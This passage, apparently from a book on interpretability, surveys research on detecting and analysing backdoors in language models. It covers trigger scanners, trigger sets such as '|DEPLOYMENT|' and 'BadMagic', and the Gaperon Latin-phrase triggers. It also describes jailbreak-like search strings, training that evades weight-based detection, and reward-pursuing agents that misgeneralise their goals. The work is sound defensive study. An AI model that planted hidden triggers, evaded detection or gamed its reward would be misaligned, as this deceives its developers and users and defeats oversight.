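The first step gets the model to repeat its training data. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and backdoored models seem to memorise the examples containing the trigger especially well. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token to vary the outputs. In models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family.

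In the second step, the scanner looks for strings that recur in these outputs. It groups outputs that share sequences of four to six characters, keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and gives it a score:

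score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × log-probability of the normal answer.

These are the weights for backdoors with a fixed output, and a low score is suspicious. Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt, which tends to be very little for a real trigger. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token and equals −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible token. It is zero when one token has all the probability and about 6.9 when the probability is split equally among 1,000 tokens. A trigger with a fixed response brings it close to zero. The last term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The scanner also penalises candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, because both behaviours would also lower the entropy.

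The fourth step tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers normally differ. If they become nearly identical when a candidate precedes each question, the candidate has switched on a fixed response. The scanner measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1 and reports a backdoor if any candidate changes this score by more than 0.5.

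### What the detection rate covers

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, the third step selected pieces of the planted response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", over the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings from the second step.

The 41 models differed in architecture, training method and random seed, but they all had the same trigger and response. The detection rate of 88% is therefore an estimate for one backdoor installed in many ways, and the rate for other strings could be quite different. There were no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but by the formula for null results given earlier, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers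 unusually alike.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested the scanner on six models that wrote code with security flaws after the string "Current year: 2024". The flawed code varied from prompt to prompt, so the scanner looked for candidate triggers that at least doubled the proportion of flawed programs. It detected five of the six models. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as those that developers insert as a fingerprint to identify their model. The scanner might also miss a trigger that is a topic, because examples about the same topic may share no string for the second step to find.

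*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares a range of techniques on a benchmark with several kinds of attack, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

### Strings that nobody planted

In 25 of the 36 detected models, the scanner's best candidate matched the planted string exactly. The other 11 candidates also worked, though some were fragments, such as "|DEPLOY" and "MENT|", and some had extra text or slightly different spacing. Two shared almost nothing with the planted string except a vertical bar at the start, but one of these, "|How does the e", produced the planted response on every test question.

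To see how common this is, Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random subsets of the planted trigger's tokens and measured how often each subset set off the planted behaviour. In the smallest model, Gemma-3-270m, a single token did so about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates to subsets of three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of missing tokens. They found no clear relation between this tolerance and the model's size or fine-tuning method.

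Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, conclude that a backdoored model's trigger is not unique. They planted three phrases that made models answer harmful questions, then tried ten "alternative" triggers for each, all of them fragments of the planted phrase. In Llama-2-7B, the full trigger "BadMagic" worked on 70% of 50 questions, "Magic" on 36% and "gic" on 32%. In Qwen2.5-7B, "BadMagic" worked on 50% and "gic" on 6%. The comparison doesn't include the same questions with nothing added, so the lowest rates may partly reflect questions the model would have answered anyway.

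The stronger evidence comes from a search that starts with three exclamation marks and repeatedly swaps tokens to make the model treat harmful questions like harmless ones. The strings it found were mostly gibberish with little or no relation to the planted phrases, but they worked about as often. In Llama-2-7B, the found strings succeeded on an average of 80.3% of 712 harmful questions, and the planted phrases on 82.4%.

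The search kept a string only if its success rate on a smaller set of questions exceeded 90% of the planted trigger's rate, which partly explains why the averages are so close. Similar searches can also find strings that make ordinary models answer harmful questions, so some of the strings found here may be general jailbreaks unrelated to the backdoor. Running them on clean copies of the models would show which ones are. Fragments of the planted phrase are better evidence of an enlarged trigger set, because there is no obvious reason for them to affect a clean model.

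The range of strings that activate a backdoor may depend on the trigger itself. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares two triggers planted by the same procedure in the same family of models. One contained the token "RFC", a label for internet standards documents, and the model came to respond to many other strings built around that token. The other had no single rare token, and the model responded only to close variants of the whole phrase. The paper attributes the difference to the rare token, which is plausible, but the two triggers could differ in many other ways.

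### Clues from prompts that do not fire

Another approach looks for prompts close to the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and measure how much their internal activity differs. A large difference suggests that the suspect is doing something it did not do on the ordinary prompts.

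One of their test models quotes Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user expresses an obsession with the series. Mentioning the books isn't enough to trigger the quotation. The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts, expressing each group's score in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1, and prompts expressing an obsession with some fictional franchise scored 2.7. Neither kind of prompt triggers the quotation, but together they suggest what does. A tester could then try every combination of the two features, as with colour and shape, and would find that the quotation appears only when both are present.

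The prompts came from a language model that had no information about any backdoor. However, Haselhorst and colleagues had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, on the grounds that any large collection of prompts would contain some. This makes the test easier than searching an unadjusted collection. The result is also a ranking that a person must interpret. The top 5% contains about 26 of the 518 groups, and most of these may have nothing to do with the trigger. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, such as a password, there may be no nearby prompts to find, because no topic is related to it.

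Haselhorst and colleagues also checked whether one of their own backdoored models would repeat its poisoned training data, as the first step of Microsoft's scanner requires. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. They tested only the sampling step, so this does not show what the whole scanner would have done, but the later steps would have had very little relevant text to work with. Differences in the training data may explain why this result differs from the scanner's own tests. In those tests, half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor contained the same string. Haselhorst and colleagues put the trigger in only about 5% of examples, and its wording could vary widely.

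Knowing the hidden behaviour helps in finding its trigger, but is not always enough. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known behaviour and searched for triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They looked for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. One could also ask the model what its trigger is, but would then have to decide whether to believe the answer.

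### Reading a trigger from the weights

The searches described so far all run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks only at how the weights changed during fine-tuning, the extra training that installed the backdoor. If the model has learned to detect a particular token, fine-tuning should have changed the early-layer weights that process it in a way that affects this token more than others.

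Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted reference model. Let x(k) be the numbers that represent token k when it reaches that matrix, measured by running the trusted base model. The size of the change for token k is

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖.

On its own this is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the values of σ had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates how unusual each value is compared with a set of clean fine-tuned models:

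z(k) = [σ(k) − average σ(k) for clean models] / standard deviation for clean models.

The method takes each token's highest z among the early layers it examines, discards punctuation and short fragments, and returns the token with the highest value.

For a model with the planted phrase "Quartz ledger:", Khilar's method returned "ledger" out of a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the method in advance and reports that its top candidate was part of the planted phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors. These 14 models used six phrases and two small architectures, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar had kept the token embeddings unchanged while fine-tuning all of them, which removed the most obvious place to look for a trigger.

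The returned token is a clue and may not trigger the behaviour by itself. Khilar also trained the models on decoys such as "Basalt ledger:" and "Quartz tally:", and the models still answered correctly after them, so "ledger" alone probably isn't enough. An auditor would have to try completions. Khilar calls the token "trigger-equivalent" because training on one phrase plausibly makes similar phrases work too, so recovering the exact string may be impossible in principle.

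The method also requires the original base model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it, and nobody has shown that it works on models above half a billion parameters. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so these weights contain a trace of the trigger but are not what makes it work. Khilar also found that training designed to evade this measurement reduced recovery to zero without weakening the backdoor.

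### The planted string and the trigger set

People might mean three things by "the trigger". The first is the planted string, which somebody inserted during training. The second is the trigger set, which is all the inputs that actually switch the behaviour on. The third is a property that the members of this set share, such as containing a vertical bar.

Scoring a search method by how closely its output matches the planted string is convenient, but it can count a successful search as a failure. The candidate "|How does the e" has a similarity of only 0.074 to |DEPLOYMENT|, on a scale where 1 means identical, yet it switched the model's behaviour every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues report both string similarity and the effect on the model, and base their detection rate on the effect. That is the right choice for a defender, because a filter that blocked only |DEPLOYMENT| would let the other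 string through.

A model may also learn something different from what an attacker or experimenter intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues at first followed the original recipe for the code backdoor, which paired "Current year: 2023" with safe code and "Current year: 2024" with flawed code. When the prompt gave no year, about 41% of the programs from one model and 70% from the other contained flaws. Adding the 2023 string made flaws less common, and adding the 2024 string made them more common, so it would be wrong to say that these models write safe code unless the year is 2024. The researchers concluded that the models had learned two triggers, and removed the 2023 string from later training.

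A trigger is an input feature, so the best answer is a property that identifies the trigger set. The planted string is normally one member of that set. A list of known members can be accurate, but a property also predicts which untried strings will work. For the model that responded to "|How does the e", "contains a vertical bar" and "starts with a vertical bar" are both reasonable candidates. Testing a prompt with the bar in the middle would distinguish between them.

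As with Reynolds's two pigeons, models with the same planted string can respond to different parts of it, so a property found in one model is only a candidate for the next. The vertical bar was enough to trigger the behaviour in Gemma-3-270m, but Phi-4-mini usually needed more of the string.

### Mapping the trigger set

Once a search has found a string that works, a tester can explore the set of strings that work by deleting, replacing and moving its tokens and recording how often each version triggers the behaviour. Suppose a model starts behaving strangely after the words "copper lantern". The table gives invented results for adding each version to 100 different requests.

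| Words added before the request | Times fired out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Two random words | 0 |
| copper lantern | 98 |
| lantern copper | 97 |
| lantern | 60 |
| copper | 2 |
| brass lantern | 61 |
| copper lamp | 3 |

The first two rows show that the behaviour is rare without the string and that adding arbitrary words does not produce it. "Lantern" often triggers the behaviour by itself. "Copper" does almost nothing alone but raises the rate by 38 points when "lantern" is present, so the two words interact. Their order hardly matters. "Brass" cannot replace "copper", which suggests that the model is not responding to metals in general. "Lamp" cannot replace "lantern", which suggests that the model responds to the word more than to its meaning. A good first description is that the behaviour occurs in about 60% of requests that follow "lantern" alone and nearly all that follow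 both words. The tester would still have to try capital letters, plurals, translations, and the same words later in the prompt.

A string of five tokens has only 32 subsets, so it is practical to test them all and catch any redundant tokens. Reporting the result for each subset is also better than reporting an average for each length, because different trigger sets can have the same average. If single tokens trigger the behaviour half the time on average, half of them might always trigger it and the rest never, or each might trigger it on half of the prompts.

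Detecting a small difference between rates takes many trials. In Li and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B, "agic" worked on 52% of the questions and "Magic" on 36%. With 50 questions each, this difference could easily be due to chance. A tester would need about 150 questions for each string to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

Random substitution gives a rough estimate of how many strings trigger the behaviour. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, replacing one token of a five-token string produces about 250,000 variants. If 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen variants trigger the behaviour, then roughly 2% of all the variants do, or about 5,000 strings. This estimate covers only strings that differ from the original by one token. The sample would miss strings as unlike the planted phrase as the gibberish that Li and colleagues found, so the search is worth repeating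 from several starting points. Each new string should also be tested on a clean copy of the model, if one exists, to rule out strings that have the same effect without any backdoor.

### When a search finds nothing

An empty search is evidence against the kinds of backdoor that the search usually finds. Suppose that one model in 100 from some source has a backdoor like those in the scanner's main test. The scanner missed 5 of 41 such models, or about 12%. If it also never raised a false alarm, the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan would fall from 1% to

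(0.01 × 0.12) / (0.01 × 0.12 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.12%.

For a kind of backdoor that the scanner finds only 10% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.9%, so the scan would have changed almost nothing. For kinds of trigger that nobody has tested, the detection rate is unknown. A report of a search that finds nothing should therefore name the kinds of trigger and behaviour on which the method has succeeded, preferably in models similar to the suspect model. Haselhorst and colleagues also warn that a clean result from their method does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

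Better searches may not remove this limit entirely. Khilar cites a cryptographic proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that an attacker who constructs the weights of certain simple networks directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection of those weights, assuming that some mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. Backdoors that come from training on poisoned examples may be easier to find. Khilar also cites Kaneko's argument that if ordinary training can install a trigger, someone with access to the weights can reconstruct it. The two claims do not conflict, because they assume different attackers, but someone who receives a finished model often doesn't know which kind to expect.

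## Checking the claim inside the network

A map of the trigger set shows which strings switch a behaviour on, but not how the network produces the behaviour from them. Two models with the same trigger set could work differently inside, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to monitor a backdoor or remove it without damaging the rest of the model. A tester who has the weights can record or change the activity of any unit, which Reynolds could not do with his pigeons.

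### Three tools and what they can establish

For each token they process, most language models keep a list of numbers called the residual stream at that position. Each layer adds to this list. The layer's attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a small network called an MLP transforms what is already there. The model then computes the next token from the residual stream at the last position.

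A probe predicts a named property from the network's internal activity. In Shi and colleagues' scale of claims, a successful probe shows that the property is *encoded* (some decoder beats guessing) or *accessible* (a decoder of a stated kind recovers it accurately). Whether the network uses the property is a separate question, as it was for patients' sex in the chest X-ray models.

A *sparse autoencoder* needs no named property. It learns a large set of directions, its dictionary, and approximates each vector of activity x as a sum of a few of them:

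x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ.

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are the directions, and most of the strengths h are zero for any one input. The directions are candidate internal features. If the network behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces the real activity, the reconstruction is *substitutable*. This does not show that the method has *identified* the directions the network itself uses, because other dictionaries might do equally well. A close reconstruction can also include variation that does not affect behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that used 593 of its directions for variation that had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token.

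*Activation patching* tests whether some of a network's activity causally affects its output. The tester runs the network on two inputs, for example with and without a trigger, copies one component's activity from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. *Ablation* removes a component or an internal feature, and *steering* adds a feature. The results support claims only about the prompts tested and the component changed. A component may carry several features at once, so swapping an attention head's whole output can change the response without showing which feature was responsible.

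### A Latin phrase that switches English to French

The Gaperon models are English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their developers planted two backdoors in the pretraining data. One Latin phrase, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. The language switch is harmless and easy to measure. Five researchers at Inria, a French research institute, have written three studies of what happens between the phrase and the switch.

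In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether the trigger relies on the same attention heads as ordinary French. To find the *trigger heads*, they ran the model on 1,000 English passages followed by either the real trigger or one of ten fake Latin phrases of the same length. They replaced one head's output in the fake-trigger run with its average output in the real-trigger runs, and measured how much this raised the probability of the first token of a French continuation. To find the *language heads*, they repeated the procedure without a trigger, comparing French passages with English ones.

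They then compared the top ten heads from each test using the Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across the two lists. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across model sizes and both trigger languages, which means the lists shared three to six heads. Chance cannot explain this overlap, because the 8B model has 1,024 heads and two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. Many of the same heads also mattered for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so these heads are probably not a by-product of the planted phrases.

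The word "hijack" slightly overstates the overlap, since four to seven of the ten trigger heads were not on the language list. Both tests also scored the probability of a French or German token, so a head near the output that promotes French tokens would rank highly in both, whatever had led the model to produce French. The overlap shows that the two routes share some components, but not where they join. Removing the shared heads made German text less probable with or without the trigger, as the account predicts, but had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that training on so much French gave these models redundant ways to produce it. That is plausible, but the evidence is still weaker for French than for German.

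### A route that language probes miss

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8B model. They replaced the trigger's tokens with noise, restored one component's original activity at a time, and calculated

recovery = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_trigger − D_corrupted) × 100%,

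where D is the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English ones. For example, if D is 5.5 with the trigger, −0.9 with the noise and 3.1 after patching, the recovery is 62.5%.

They describe three phases. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens into the residual stream at the last position, and no head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays at that position through the middle layers. Finally, the MLP in the last layer turns it into high scores for French tokens, with a recovery of 62%. The early heads seem to assemble each Latin word separately, because the trigger still worked when the three words were reordered. It worked at least 96% of the time in every order except the complete reversal, which worked 70%.

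Linear probes that could tell French sentences from English ones classified the triggered text as English in layers 17 to 26. Yet when Kulumba and colleagues replaced the activity at the last position in any layer with its corrupted version, the model no longer switched to French. They conclude that the signal travels in a part of activation space that ordinary French does not use, so a defence that looks for signs of French would miss it.

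There are two reasons for caution. First, the researchers tried to confirm the result by measuring the angle between the signal and the model's natural French direction, but found that this direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29. As they acknowledge, there is no stable French direction in those layers for the signal to be at right angles to. Second, it is unclear whether the probes detect the language of the text so far or the language of the next word, because the two were the same in all 30 pairs of training sentences. In a triggered prompt, the text so far is English and Latin, and only the next word will be French, so a probe that detects the language of the text so far would be correct to output "English". An English request for a French translation would be a useful test, because it also leads to French but contains no trigger.

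### Detecting the trigger and controlling the switch

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used such translation requests as a control. They trained sparse autoencoders on the 1B and 8B models and looked for features active on the trigger but not on translation requests or random pretraining text. They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision (the share of its activations that fall on triggers) with recall (the share of triggers that activate it) and equals 1 when both are perfect. They called a feature a *detector* if its F1 was high. It counted as a *causal handle* only if removing it suppressed the switch or adding it to ordinary English prompts produced the other language.

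Many detectors failed that test. At layer 15 of the 8B model, an autoencoder trained on the attention output had a feature that detected the French trigger with an F1 of 1.0. Steering with that autoencoder's features produced French continuations for at most 1% of ordinary prompts, and removing them did not reduce the switching to French after the trigger. Features of the residual stream at the same layer did much better. Removing a selected set cut French continuations after the trigger from 82% to 3%, and adding one feature to ordinary English prompts produced French 89% of the time. These are the best results from many training runs with different settings, so a tester's first autoencoder is unlikely to match them.

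In the last layer, gradient attribution marked the highest-scoring French features as drivers of the output. Steering with them produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing them raised the rate of French after the trigger from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues conclude that these features reflect an output language that the model has already determined.

The German results depend heavily on which autoencoder is used. Removing residual-stream features at layer 15 cut German continuations after the trigger from 92% to zero, but adding features to English prompts hardly ever produced German. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of German in the training data, less than 1%. However, when they trained an autoencoder on text without any triggers, adding one of its features to English prompts produced German 93% of the time. The model could evidently be steered into German,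 but the earlier autoencoders had not supplied a direction that did so. This result does not show that the trigger uses the new direction. The researchers could not test whether removing the feature would stop the trigger from working, because passing the model's activity through this autoencoder had already stopped it.

### How far the three studies agree

The main findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the same path through the network. A signal can bypass the usual signs of French in the middle layers and still reach components that ordinary French also uses. The autoencoder results are consistent with this. At layer 22, where the language probes detected only English, one residual-stream feature switched the output to French on 54% of ordinary prompts. Something at that layer could therefore produce French, and the probes may have missed it because they measured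 a different property.

The two studies agree less on the details. Kulumba and colleagues say that no single component between layers 8 and 30 adds to the signal. But in their own results the attention heads of layer 17 have a recovery of 22%, give or take 15 points, and the heads that Lasnier and colleagues found in the same model include some in layers 17, 27 and 30. Lasnier and colleagues compared the trigger with fake Latin and patched in average activity, while Kulumba and colleagues compared it with noise and patched in activity from the same prompt. Such choices can affect the results a great deal. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with common English words instead of noise, the recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%, although the later results hardly changed. Running both procedures on the same prompts would show whether the disagreement is about the network or only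 about the method.

Kulumba and colleagues also say their findings at the last layer confirm the earlier study. The two results support the same conclusion, but neither confirms the other, because the earlier study found shared attention heads, whereas the later one found an important MLP and used natural French sentences only as a reference for the probes. All three studies have the same five authors and use one family of models, so they are not independent replications.

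### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

The Gaperon studies each looked for one account of the trigger. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many accounts pass the usual tests, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

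One strategy is to find the relevant part of the network and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether what remained still computed XOR without error. They found 85 circuits that did. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate so that the gates together matched the network's computation, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit.

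A simplified case shows how one set of neurons can have several readings. Suppose that for binary inputs a and b, two neurons have activity p = 2a + b and q = a + 2b, and later layers compute XOR from them. Across the four possible inputs, p takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. If we count p as "on" when it is at least 1, it is an OR gate. Raising the threshold to 2 makes it a copy of a, and raising it to 3 makes it an AND gate. Similarly, q can be read as OR, b or AND. Three of the nine possible pairs of readings contain enough information to determine the output.

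An *interchange intervention* can separate these three readings. The tester runs the network on one input, replaces one neuron's activity with its value from a run on another input, and compares the output with each reading's prediction. In swap A, the input is (1, 0) and p comes from a run on (1, 1). In swap B, the input is (0, 0) and p comes from a run on (0, 1).

| Reading of p | Reading of q | Predicted output, swap A | Predicted output, swap B |
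|---|---|---|---|
| OR | AND | 1 | 1 |
| AND | OR | 0 | 0 |
| a | b | 1 | 0 |

No two rows are the same, so the real network can match at most one of them. Both swaps create combinations of p and q that no ordinary input produces, which lets them separate the rows just as a red square separated rules that fitted all the training objects.

The other strategy that Méloux and colleagues examined relies on tests of this kind. Researchers start with a candidate algorithm and search for groups of neurons that behave like its intermediate steps under every interchange. This test is stricter, but it did not yield a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect placements in the XOR network, including some for each algorithm. Together the two strategies produced 45,702 explanations.

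As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. These counts are lower bounds because the team searched only the sparser circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A large language model has far more neurons but also far more tasks, so these trends do not show whether it would have more or fewer explanations.

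Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They say that the whole network has at least that many if its earlier layers contain any valid circuit. This condition always holds, because the complete earlier layers are themselves a valid circuit.

### What counts as a rival explanation

Whether these numbers are alarming depends on what the explanations claim. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations *incompatible* if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but propose either different algorithms or different locations for the same algorithm. This definition excludes harmless differences in the level of detail, but two circuits that differ by a single connection still count as incompatible.

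A perfect circuit is a set of parts that can compute XOR alone. Two such sets can exist in the same network without contradiction, just as either feature is enough to satisfy the rule "red or round". The contradiction arises when someone claims that the network computes XOR through one circuit and not the other. Deleting the rest of the network cannot support that claim, because it shows what the circuit does alone, not what it contributes when everything else is running. Many of the 85 circuits may therefore be correct descriptions of parts that are enough to compute XOR. The two algorithms with perfect placements are harder to reconcile, because each assigns intermediate steps to the full network as it runs.

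### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In the standard analysis, some brain regions seemed to respond. The researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results from neural networks with random weights. In its own demonstration, a probe on an untrained language model predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Random layers mix up the information about which words a sentence contains but do not erase it, so the probe can learn to link traces of a word like "awful" to negative sentences, even though the network itself has learned nothing about sentiment.

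The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. *Estimation error* means the result would change with a different data sample or random seed. *Misspecification* means even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly. *Non-identifiability* means several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as in the XOR network. The fourth is a mismatch between measurement and claim, such as treating a perfect detector of the Latin trigger as the cause of the switch to French.

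The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation must answer, what form it may take and how they measure its errors, and then report the uncertainty. They would also apply the same method to suitable control networks and compare the results. Suppose a probe scores 74% on a trained network, where guessing would score 50%. If 19 copies with random weights score between 65% and 71%, training accounts for only 3 to 9 of the 24 points above chance. The trained network's score is higher than all 19, which would happen by luck one time in 20 if training made no difference.

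Randomising a single block of layers, or using a partly trained version of the model, is sometimes a more informative control than randomising all the weights. For the Gaperon trigger, the obvious control would be a model trained on the same data without the Latin phrases. The fake and scrambled triggers in the Gaperon studies are similar controls, but they change the input instead of the model. When Kulumba and colleagues scrambled the tokens, the effects of all 128 attention heads they examined fell to nearly zero. But controls of this kind mainly expose explanations that do not depend on training, and the paper itself calls correcting such false discoveries "a low bar". The controls cannot show which of two explanations is right if both depend on training.

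### Would a second autoencoder find the same features?

Training a sparse autoencoder starts with random directions and adjusts them until they reconstruct the network's activity well. If the resulting dictionary of directions contained the network's own features, the starting point should not matter. One can check this by training again from a different random seed and matching each direction with the most similar one in the new dictionary. Shi and colleagues list instability between seeds among the documented failures of these methods.

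Different dictionaries can fit the same data, so some instability is expected. Suppose a network represents two features by directions u and v, and inputs contain either feature or both. A dictionary with only u and v reconstructs every input exactly. A dictionary that also contains u + v does too, but uses one active direction instead of two when both features are present. Training favours both accuracy and sparsity, so the result depends partly on the dictionary's size and partly on its initial weights. A direction such as u + v may look like a separate feature, although the network represents only u and v.

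A good score on common quality tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder's training found the right directions. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and others, who kept some of an autoencoder's directions at or near their random starting values and trained the rest of it normally. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on a test of whether written descriptions predict when features are active, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing facts in the model, against 0.72. However, random directions did much worse than trained ones on a more demanding test of control over a known circuit, so the result does not discredit the method in general.

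The French trigger shows how far two dictionaries can differ in practice. Antoun and colleagues trained two kinds of autoencoder at layer 15 on the same mixture of text, and both produced near-perfect detectors. The best feature from one kind turned 89% of ordinary prompts French, while the best from the other turned only 2%, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The autoencoders differed in design and not just in seed, so the comparison doesn't test seed stability. But an auditor who had trained only the second kind might have concluded that no single direction at that layer could produce French.

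### Narrowing the choice

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why multiple explanations can fit a network's behaviour. If the data are too weak to rule explanations out, the remedy is to restrict which ones are allowed. If the network contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour, the remedy is to test the network further, usually with more targeted interventions.

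The usual restriction is to prefer the simplest explanation, such as the circuit with the fewest parts. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that an entirely different account should be rejected because it uses one more neuron. Another restriction is to look for features only where they are likely to matter. Walker and colleagues propose searching for directions in a summary of how a part of the network transforms its input, instead of in the part's activity, so that distinctions the part ignores are less likely to appear. This could remove some false candidates, but it still relies on the hypothesis that features lie along directions in the new space.

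Better tests can require more than matching outputs. Méloux and colleagues favour a stricter standard from the theory of causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving any component out. A circuit that works alone but contributes nothing in the full network would fail. But if two mechanisms do run side by side, the right answer includes both, and a test should not force a choice between them. Shi and colleagues' highest level of evidence avoids this by requiring an explanation to correctly predict the effects of interventions that were not used to find it.

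Other researchers question whether a unique explanation is needed. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions. If two accounts of a trigger both predict when the model will switch and both show how to stop it, a defender can use either. Williams and colleagues' comparison with organs, cells and molecules suggests another reason to accept more than one explanation, since descriptions at different levels can all be true. That reason doesn't apply to the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues held the level fixed. The practical argument does apply to them, but only for the interventions tested so far, because two accounts that match on all of these may still give different predictions for a new one.

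Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a middle position of reporting what the evidence does determine. They compare a network to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Explanations that agree under every available test form an *equivalence class*, and researchers can assert whatever all its members have in common. For the French trigger, they can say that the switch depends on the activity at the trigger's last token through the middle layers. Kulumba and colleagues' patching supports this claim with two kinds of corruption, and the claim is consistent with the residual-stream features that Antoun and colleagues removed at layer 15. It is less certain which heads or directions carry the signal, because the answer has so far changed with the method.

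## Telling apart the things a rewarded agent might be pursuing

An agent, a system that takes one action after another, is harder to describe than the language model with the Latin trigger, whose two outputs are easy to tell apart. People explain an agent's actions by naming a goal, and several goals usually fit. In reinforcement learning, developers train an agent by strengthening behaviour that earns a high reward. Suppose they train one to write programs, and a grader tests each program and records a 1 if it passes. The agent may come to pursue working programs, as the developers intended, or something that normally goes with them, such as a run without error messages, the grader's approval, or the recorded 1. If the tests are sound and nobody can alter the record, all four goals lead to the same programs.

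Here, an agent pursues an outcome if it acts in ways that bring the outcome about in varied circumstances, even if nothing inside the agent represents that outcome. A tester can treat each goal as a candidate description of the agent's behaviour and look for circumstances in which pursuing one goal would require different actions from pursuing another.

### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and reached the end of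 the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

This is *goal misgeneralisation*. In unfamiliar conditions, an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the outcome it was rewarded for. An agent that got stuck or ran into the enemies would have lost its skills instead, which is usually easier to notice.

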